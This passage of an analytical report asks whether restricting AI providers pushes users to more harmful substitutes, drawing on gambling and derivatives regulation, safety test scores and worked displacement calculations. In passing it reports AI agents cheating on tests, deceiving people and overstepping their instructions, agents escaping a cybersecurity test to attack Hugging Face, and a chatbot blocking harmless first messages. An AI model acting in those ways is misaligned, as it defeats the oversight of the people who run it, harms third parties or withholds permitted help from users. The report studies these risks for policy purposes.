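|---|---|---|
| Claude | 2% | 7% |
| Meta AI | not available | 5% |
| ChatGPT | 62% | 38% |
| Gemini | 62% | 67% |

OpenAI's newest model cheats least in Gray Swan's test, but the company did poorly here. However, Steel and colleagues tested older and smaller models. For example, the free ChatGPT account mostly ran GPT-5.3-mini. The API ran a different version, so it is also hard to say why ChatGPT's app did better than its API.

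All four of the Claude app's failures came in the six conversations about sexual deepfakes, where it told the user about tools for making them. Meta AI failed in two of six. For this harm alone, a user who switched from Claude to Meta AI would have moved to a safer provider, as far as so few conversations can show. Meta AI's failure rate was low partly because it blocked conversations at their harmless first message. Such blocks give ordinary users a reason to leave.

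The results also depend on when the test was run. Google replaced one Gemini model with a newer one during the study, and Steel and colleagues repeated the API test. The overall failure rate rose only slightly, from 58% to 62%. But failures on self-harm fell from 10 of 12 conversations to 4 of 12, while failures on the bullying of children rose from 1 of 6 to 6 of 6.

Other companies build their own apps on these APIs. Someone who leaves the Gemini or ChatGPT app for one of these apps may end up using the same model with fewer or more filters. The difference would not be clear from the model's name or country of origin.

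### What a provider can see

A score from one conversation doesn't measure what the provider does afterwards. A provider that runs the model on its own servers can notice that an account keeps trying to get help with a weapon, then close the account, warn other companies or call the police. Anthropic recently said it had found and disrupted attempts to use one of its models for activity that could support the development of biological weapons (Vallance (2026), in *Chinese AI tool told researchers how to make bioweapons*).

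Persistence makes this important. Gray Swan estimates the chance that a single attempt to get help with chemical weapons succeeds at 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon, a ratio of about four. If every attempt had the same independent chance, someone who tried 50 times would succeed at least once with a probability of

1 − 0.986⁵⁰ ≈ 51%

on Astra and 95% on Neon. The ratio falls to less than two, because a patient attacker usually gets through either way. But if OpenAI closed the account after ten attempts, the chance on Astra would be only 13%. Monitoring would then cut the risk by a factor of almost four, which the test score does not show at all. An attacker who can open new accounts would recover some of that.

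A developer cannot do any of this for weights that someone has downloaded. Because users can also remove the safeguards, CAISI treats its results for open-weight models as a lower bound on how easily people can misuse them. GLM-5.2's refusals of malicious hacking requests protect against a casual user, but not against one who can modify the model or who downloads a modified copy.

This applies equally to American open-weight models such as gpt-oss, but not to everyone who uses an open-weight model. When people use DeepSeek through its own API or another host, the company running the model can watch for misuse if it wants to. Airbnb can keep logs of what its customers ask its version of Qwen, although the developer has no oversight of that use. When an individual runs a private copy, no one else has oversight either.

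Monitoring also has to lead to action. In February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. Steel and colleagues report that OpenAI's systems had flagged the attacker's conversations with ChatGPT months earlier. About a dozen employees reviewed the account and some wanted to tell the police, but managers decided that the threat was not "credible and imminent". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later apologised, and the company lowered its threshold for reporting. If the attacker had used a downloaded model, no company would have seen the conversations, so none could have flagged them or reported them to the police.

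Agents that misbehave on their own are easier to catch, at least for now. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue by the AI evaluator METR, includes 25 cases in which an agent both overstepped its instructions and deceived someone. No agent in the catalogue effectively disabled monitoring or erased its logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could catch all the catalogued cases. A business that runs agents on downloaded weights can monitor them too, but it has to set up the monitoring itself.

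### From test scores to a harm ratio

No source yet gives a harm ratio for AI in real use. To calculate one, researchers would need to know how much harm each provider's models cause and how much people use them. Steel and colleagues found that none of the four companies they studied publishes incident data for its consumer app. The largest public collection, Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad*, contains 3,607 reports of misbehaving agents, taken from websites such as GitHub. An automated classifier rated 3.4% of them severe. But nobody has verified the reports, and a popular product will collect more complaints than an obscure one even if the popular one is safer.

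There may be no recorded cases of the most serious harms to compare across providers. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* makes predictions about how a first large AI-enabled terrorist attack might happen. If no provider's model has contributed to such an attack, the observed ratio between providers is undefined, because both counts are zero.

Good test scores also don't rule out misbehaviour outside the test. OpenAI and Anthropic have the lowest cheating rates in Gray Swan's tracker and are among the most closely watched AI companies. Yet in July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face (Faisal), and a British evaluation found agents based on both companies' models taking unauthorised actions online (Stokel-Walker, in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*).

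The tests do suggest plausible ranges for particular harms, if each failure does the same amount of damage whichever model commits it:

| Harm | Move | Ratio | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering malicious requests | US models to DeepSeek R1-0528 (2025) | about 12 | 9% |
| Cheating by agents | Claude Fable 5.2 to the four open-weight models | 4 to 11 | 9% to 25% |
| Cheating by agents | Grok 4.7 to the same four models | 0.3 to 0.9 | cannot raise harm |
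| Help with chemical weapons | GPT-6.2 Astra to Gemini 4 Neon | 2 to 4 | 25% to 50% |
| Online harms | ChatGPT's app to Gemini's app | about 1.7 | 57% |
| Cyberattacks, safeguards aside | Leading US models to Kimi K3 | 0.6 or less | cannot raise harm |

An overall ratio would be an average of such numbers, weighted by how much each kind of harm contributes to the original provider's total. Suppose an alternative is 12 times as bad at refusing malicious requests and no worse in any other way. If those requests cause half of the original provider's harm, the overall ratio is 0.5 × 12 + 0.5 × 1 = 6.5, and a restriction backfires once 15% of the blocked use moves to the alternative. If they cause 5% of the harm, the ratio is 1.55 and the threshold rises to 65%. The overall ratio depends on the weights as much as on the test scores, and nobody has measured the weights.

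## What the cases share, and how far gambling and derivatives predict AI

Whether a restriction backfires depends on how much use moves to other providers and how harmful those providers are. Percentages in the table are shares of blocked use unless the cell gives another base.

| Restriction | Substitute at hand | Its price and quality | Enforcement against it | What stopped | What moved | Evidence |
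|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age checks on adult sites, US states | Sites that ignored the law | Free, similar | Weak | 20% | 20% (60% circumvention) | Good |
| Slot machines, Norway | Bingo halls, foreign websites | Similar games, less handy | Payment ban from 2010 | Up to 72% | About 28%, not counting foreign sites | Fair |
| Deposit limits, Netherlands | Illegal websites | Similar games, no limits | Fines and orders | Uncertain | Perhaps 55%, perhaps none | Poor |
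| Real-money games, India | Offshore betting sites | Same games, easy payment | Blocked links | 29–35% | 65–71% | Poor |
| Leverage cap, United States | Foreign brokers | More leverage, hard to join | Brokers' own identity checks | Unknown (trading fell 23%) | Apparently little | Good on the fall, poor on the move |
| Leverage caps, EU and Australia | Offshore affiliates, professional status | Same brand, more leverage | Curbs on advertising | Unknown (retail losses fell in Australia) | Unknown | Fair on the fall, poor on the move |
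| Larger contracts, South Korea | US funds, crypto exchanges | More leverage | Rules for Korean brokers | Unknown | Unknown | Poor |
| ChatGPT, Italy | Bing, Copilot | Similar or narrower | None | Unknown | Unknown | Poor |
| OpenAI's API, China | Domestic models, Azure | Cheaper and weaker, or the same model | None | Unknown | Unknown | Poor |
| Claude Fable 5, worldwide | Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, GLM-5.2 | Cheaper, somewhat weaker | None | Unknown | Unknown (no rush in three days) | Poor |
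| Refusals and capability tiers | Rival and open-weight models | Varies | None | Unknown | Unknown | Poor |
| Models of real people, Civitai | Copies on Hugging Face | Free, identical | Weak | Unknown | Over 5,000 files, use unknown | Poor |
| Weights that US developers withhold | Chinese open-weight models | Cheaper, 4–10 months behind | No general ban | Unknown | Unknown | Poor |

Four cases have an estimate of the displacement share, and none is an AI case. The estimates vary too widely for their average to be a useful forecast. The circumstances that accompanied more or less displacement may be a better guide. But the cases are few and always differ in several circumstances at once, so the conditions below are hypotheses that fit most of them.

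### Conditions that go with displacement

Displacement was largest in India, where two-thirds of the players surveyed already used offshore sites before the ban and so didn't need to open new accounts or form new habits. Adult websites fit this pattern worst. Sites that ignored the law already had half of all viewing time, yet only a fifth of the blocked hours moved to them. Most of the rest apparently stayed on the blocked sites through VPNs, since people have little reason to switch services when a block is easy to get around.

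The Indian figures may also be too high. Business Today (2026) reports that one in three former players moved to offshore sites, far fewer than the 86% who used such sites in the surveys by Banerjee and Banerjee. A third of players could still account for most of the money if they were the biggest spenders.

Heavy users are more likely to move. Of the 17 Norwegians with gambling problems who were still playing the machines when the ban came, eight gambled as much as before or more. The US leverage cap fits this pattern least well of the cases. The traders who used the most leverage had the strongest reason to leave, but departures did not measurably increase, and this group's losses fell by about 40%. Heavy use doesn't always mean strong demand. Engebø and colleagues summarise a study that followed frequent slot machine players in Norway, half of whom cut down or quit after the ban.

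A third condition is that the restriction binds only licensed providers. The Dutch deposit limits apply to companies that the regulator can punish, but illegal operators can ignore them at little risk. The regulator's chairman says it hardly ever collects the fines it imposes on illegal operators (Tupikova, 2026, *KSA Works on an EU White List With Google*). Norway is the exception, because its 2007 ban did not cover foreign websites, yet the share of people gambling on them rose only from 3.6% to 4.2%.

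Providers can also steer users elsewhere, as CFD brokers did when they advertised their own offshore affiliates. Search engines have a similar effect in the Netherlands. Focus Gaming News' *Dutch study finds rise in traffic to illegal gambling sites* describes a study by KVA, a quality mark for websites that refer players to gambling firms. KVA looked at sites that people find by searching for "casino without limits" or "casino without Cruks" (the Dutch self-exclusion register). Traffic to them rose from 172,576 in October 2024, when the limits began, to more than a million in March 2025.

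The number of unlicensed sites at the top of these results rose from 19 to 72. If the traffic figures cover the same sites, traffic per site grew by only about 50%. The limits may not have caused all of the growth. According to the Ksa, more than 111,000 people were on the self-exclusion register by January 2026, and none of them can play on a licensed site. KVA used its results to argue against further limits on legal advertising, which is how affiliates earn their living.

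The Netherlands also fits the steering condition worst. Despite all this traffic, the regulator estimated in October 2026 that losses to illegal operators fell by a third between 2024 and 2025, although a change in method may explain much of the fall.

### Conditions that go with reduction

Restrictions work best when people use a product only because it is convenient. Engebø and colleagues distinguish physical access (the game is at hand), social access (friends and family accept it) and cognitive access (the player understands how it works). Slot machines in grocery shops were easy to reach and understand, but in 2007 most Norwegians did not find foreign casino websites easy to reach or understand.

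India fits this condition worst. Its games were on people's phones, and companies promoted them heavily. The University of Exeter's *“Exploitative” online money gaming in India causing financial, health and social harm* describes an analysis alleging that some spent up to 70% of their revenue on promotion. Yet most of the surveyed players' spending moved to offshore sites, because those were available on the same phones. Removing a convenient product therefore ends the use it created only if the alternatives are less convenient.

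Some Indian players filled the time in other ways. Business Today reports that former players' daily engagement with music streaming rose by 43% and with very short serial dramas by 40%. But their time on free games rose only from 62 to 66 minutes a day. None of these figures shows how much gambling the new activities replaced.

The effort of switching also keeps people from moving. US currency traders who wanted a foreign broker had to pass passport and bank checks, which may be why so few seem to have left. Civitai fits this pattern least well. Moving thousands of image models to another site took a lot of work, but a group of volunteers did it for everyone, so ordinary users only had to find the archive.

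Finally, regulators can extend their rules to the substitutes or offer a safer substitute themselves. South Korea applied its rules on leveraged funds to foreign ones. Norway's state operator launched its own online casino games in 2014. Engebø and colleagues cite a panel study of 5,809 people, few of whom played online casino or bingo games in 2013. By 2015, half of those players had stopped, and half of those who still played were using the state games.

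Rules that also cover the substitutes do little if users can get round them. Australia bans under-16s from several social media platforms, which should stop them from moving from one to another. But *Government Has a Choice*, by the Canadian law professor Michael Geist, cites three months of data showing that about 70% of the under-16s who were active before the ban still had access to at least one of the platforms.

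### Seven predictions for AI

If AI users behave like gamblers and traders, the conditions lead to the following predictions.

| Restriction | Prediction | AI case | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| API or app cut-off | Without good substitutes, users try to get round the block | Italy, 2023 | Held: searches for VPNs jumped, though nobody knows how much use continued |
| API or app cut-off | With good substitutes and a long block, use moves | China since 2024 | Could not be tested: no figures for use before the block |
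| API or app cut-off | Where switching is easy, use moves at once | Fable 5, June 2026 | Failed in the first three days, then could not be tested |
| Capability tier | Specialists leave before casual users | Security researchers and biologists | Could not be tested |
| Capability tier | A refusal drives away more users than a weaker answer | Votes and ratings | Fits people's opinions, but nobody has measured switching |
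| Limit on weights | A popular model stays available after its withdrawal | Civitai | Held for the files, but use is unknown |
| Limit on weights | Users of withheld models turn to open rivals | Chinese models | Could not be tested: price and quality also favoured the rivals |

The failed prediction is the most useful one, because in June 2026 nearly every condition for displacement was present. Chinese models had 61% of the tokens on OpenRouter in February (Gülen, 2026, *Chinese AI models hit 61% market share on OpenRouter*). According to OpenRouter, developers can switch models by changing only the model's name in their code. Yet during the first three days without Fable 5, traffic to Z.ai's GLM models was below its earlier average. At the end of the month, Anthropic still had more traffic than before Fable 5's launch.

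One likely reason is that the closest substitute was Anthropic's own Opus 4.8. Anthropic had also made it easy for developers to fall back on Opus whenever Fable 5's safeguards blocked a request. AINews' *Anthropic Claude Fable 5* reports that developers could set up this fallback on Anthropic's servers or in their own software. Similarly, players in Finland who lost access to a slot machine moved to the same company's other machines. The list therefore also needs to include whether the restricted provider has a good second-best product of its own, since fewer users change provider if it does.

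The test also lasted only three days, from Saturday to Monday, and few companies replace a supplier in one working day. After that, GLM-5.2's arrival obscured any effect of the suspension.

The trading cases also suggest that companies that earn money from verified users will verify too many. European brokers urged clients to apply for professional status, and in Australia a few firms accounted for most of the reclassifications. AI companies also earn money from verified users, but they have more to lose, because a serious attack by one approved user could badly damage a company's reputation. If OpenAI and Anthropic published how many applicants they approve and how many approved users they later ban, outsiders could check whether they are verifying too many.

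### Where the comparison breaks down

Price gaps are much larger in AI. An offshore casino that pays out 97% of stakes instead of 95% is 40% cheaper for the player, who loses 3% of stakes on average instead of 5%. GLM-5.2 cost 90% less per token than Fable 5. The gap per task can be smaller if the cheaper model uses more tokens. *Quantitative Analysis* puts consumption per task at about 42,000 tokens for GLM-5.2, 41,000 for Opus 4.8 and 16,000 for GPT-5.5. GLM-5.2 therefore kept its price advantage over Opus 4.8 but lost more than half of its advantage over GPT-5.5.

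Cheap AI substitutes attract customers even without a restriction, so a simple before-and-after comparison overstates displacement more in AI than in gambling. But a restriction may also introduce customers to a cheaper product that they keep using after access returns. A deposit limit is less likely to have this effect, because an illegal casino loses its main attraction to a restricted player once the limit is lifted.

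Regulators also have fewer ways to act against a copied model. An illegal casino needs customers' deposits, so a government can tell banks to block the payments, as Norway did. The casino also needs to be easy to find, so the Dutch regulator is working with Google on a European white list. But someone can run a downloaded model on a private computer without making a payment or connecting to the internet.

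Most of the gambling evidence concerns individuals, while many of the largest AI customers are companies. A company may need months to test a new model and approve its supplier, so it may hardly react to a short interruption. But it may also move work to another provider after the restriction ends because it fears another one, whereas a gambler has less reason to plan for the next deposit limit.

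Companies can also divide their work between suppliers. *Quantitative Analysis* quotes one observer who expected "partial routing, not overnight replacement" from GLM-5.2. Services such as MixRoute (2026), which announced it would sell GPT-5.6 and Fable 5 through one account, make this easier. Gamblers also use several suppliers. The average Dutch player visited 3.2 licensed sites in the second half of 2025, up from 2.8 a year earlier.

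AI substitutes also improve faster. Foreign casinos took years to become as convenient for Norwegians as the old slot machines, whereas open-weight models reach the cybersecurity abilities of the best closed models in six to seven months. Attackers who switch get a weaker tool at first, but a few months later they may have one as capable as the model they lost, with no monitoring. A restriction can therefore reduce harm in its first half-year and increase it in the second, even if the displacement share never changes.

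The comparison is weakest for rare and severe harms. Gambling harms people mostly through lost money, so a displacement share measured in money gives heavy losers roughly the right weight. For AI, a share measured in tokens doesn't weight users by the harm they could do, because the few most dangerous users may account for almost none of the tokens.

### The case that restrictions backfire

Geist makes this argument about proposals to ban Canadian children from using chatbots. He expects a teenager who can't use ChatGPT or Claude to turn to an open model running on a laptop, or to "offshore services with no safety teams at all". The large companies employ safety staff, direct suicidal users to help, and have reputations to protect. A ban could therefore cut off the most vulnerable teenagers from the providers most likely to notice that they are in trouble.

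Geist also thinks a chatbot ban would be harder to enforce than a social media ban. Other companies build apps on the same models, and Google, Microsoft and Apple have put AI into search, office software and operating systems. A narrow ban would miss most of these, while a broad one would require Canadians to prove their age for much of what they do online. Teenagers would also lose help with homework, coding and medical questions.

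Banerjee and Banerjee make a similar argument for a regulated gambling market in India. A licensed platform can check customers' identities, show them their losses and let them bar themselves from gambling. The ban ended any chance of requiring platforms to do this.

Geist doesn't estimate how many teenagers would move. Installing a model on a laptop takes some skill, and many who use a chatbot only because it is popular and easy might stop. His figure from Australia shows that a ban can fail, but the 70% got around the ban and still had access to regulated platforms, where the companies' safety teams still work. The figure therefore doesn't show that a ban sends children to worse providers.

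He does want regulation. He proposes that companies disclose their safety policies and have an enforceable duty to act responsibly, and that stronger privacy law cover both what users type and what models reveal about people. He cites California's SB 243, which requires providers of companion chatbots to tell users that they are talking to a machine and to have a protocol for users at risk of suicide. The governor vetoed a second bill that might have kept minors from using such chatbots at all. Rules like SB 243 and those he proposes keep safer providers available, but they can still push users elsewhere. The Dutch deposit limits also regulate how a service operates, and they raised the fear that gamblers would move to less safe providers.

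### The case for accepting some displacement

The Dutch regulator's chairman, Michel Groothuizen, concedes in SBC News that deposit limits may push some players to illegal sites, but he still opposes easing them. The best argument for his position is that illegal casinos can always offer higher limits than licensed ones, so if regulators dropped every protection that some customers dislike, the least careful provider would in effect decide how much protection everyone gets.

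Displacement figures also leave out people who never start gambling. Engebø and colleagues cite surveys in which the share of Norwegian teenagers who gambled fell from 78.5% in 2002 to 64.3% in 2010. The survey researchers attribute the drop mainly to the slot machine reform. Even if every existing player had moved elsewhere, keeping new players from starting could eventually have reduced harm.

Dutch licensed revenue fell when the limits began and then levelled off, which is not what one would expect if customers were steadily leaving. Evans reports that it rose by about 11% in the first half of 2026, to around €670 million, possibly helped by the football World Cup. Still, the limits seem to have had a lasting effect. In 2025, licensed online gambling grew by 11% across the EU, according to an industry estimate that the Ksa cites, while Dutch revenue stayed at about €100 million a month.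 Higher taxes and advertising bans also contributed to that difference.

But licensed revenue doesn't show what happened to the people who left. If they were the worst-affected gamblers, total losses could have fallen while the most serious harm grew.

Supporters of staged AI release can make a stronger argument than gambling regulators can. As long as a withheld model such as Mythos Preview is better at hacking than its rivals, attackers who switch to a rival get a weaker tool. This argument holds only until a rival catches up, and it assumes that defenders use the delay to fix their software.

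### A calculation for a chatbot ban

Suppose a country bans 100 teenagers from mainstream chatbots, which they had all used equally. Five of them are vulnerable and suffer half of the total harm. After the ban, half of the vulnerable teenagers and 10% of the others move to an unmoderated service, and the rest stop using chatbots.

A tenth of the 95 teenagers who are not vulnerable move, which is 9.5, and half of the five vulnerable teenagers move, which is 2.5. That makes 12 in total, so the displacement share is 12%. But those 12 account for 30% of the harm. The 95 suffer half of the harm, so the tenth of them who move account for 5% (0.5 × 0.1). The vulnerable five suffer the other half, so the half of them who move account for 25% (0.5 × 0.5).

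The result depends on which of the two shares goes into the formula, and on the harm ratio:

| Share used in the formula | Unmoderated service twice as harmful | Unmoderated service four times as harmful |
|---|---|---|
| 12% (share of use that moves) | Harm falls by 76% | Harm falls by 52% |
| 30% (share of harm that moves) | Harm falls by 40% | Harm rises by 20% |

The correct share is 30%, because it accounts for which teenagers move. A government that counted hours of use would find only 12% and could call the ban a success while it was increasing harm. Geist's argument therefore requires both that vulnerable teenagers are much more likely to move than others and that the service they move to is more than 3.3 times as harmful as the one they leave. If either assumption is wrong, the ban reduces harm in this example.

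The ban can reduce harm and still be a mistake, because 88 teenagers lose something useful. If the average teenager suffers 1 unit of harm from mainstream chatbots, total harm before the ban is 100 units. If the unmoderated service is twice as harmful, the ban prevents 40 units of harm. It is worthwhile only if the benefit each of the 88 loses is less than 40/88, or about 0.45 units. Gambling regulators can usually ignore this lost benefit, since few people think missing an hour at a slot machine is a serious loss. For a chatbot that helps with homework, it could be the largest term in the calculation.
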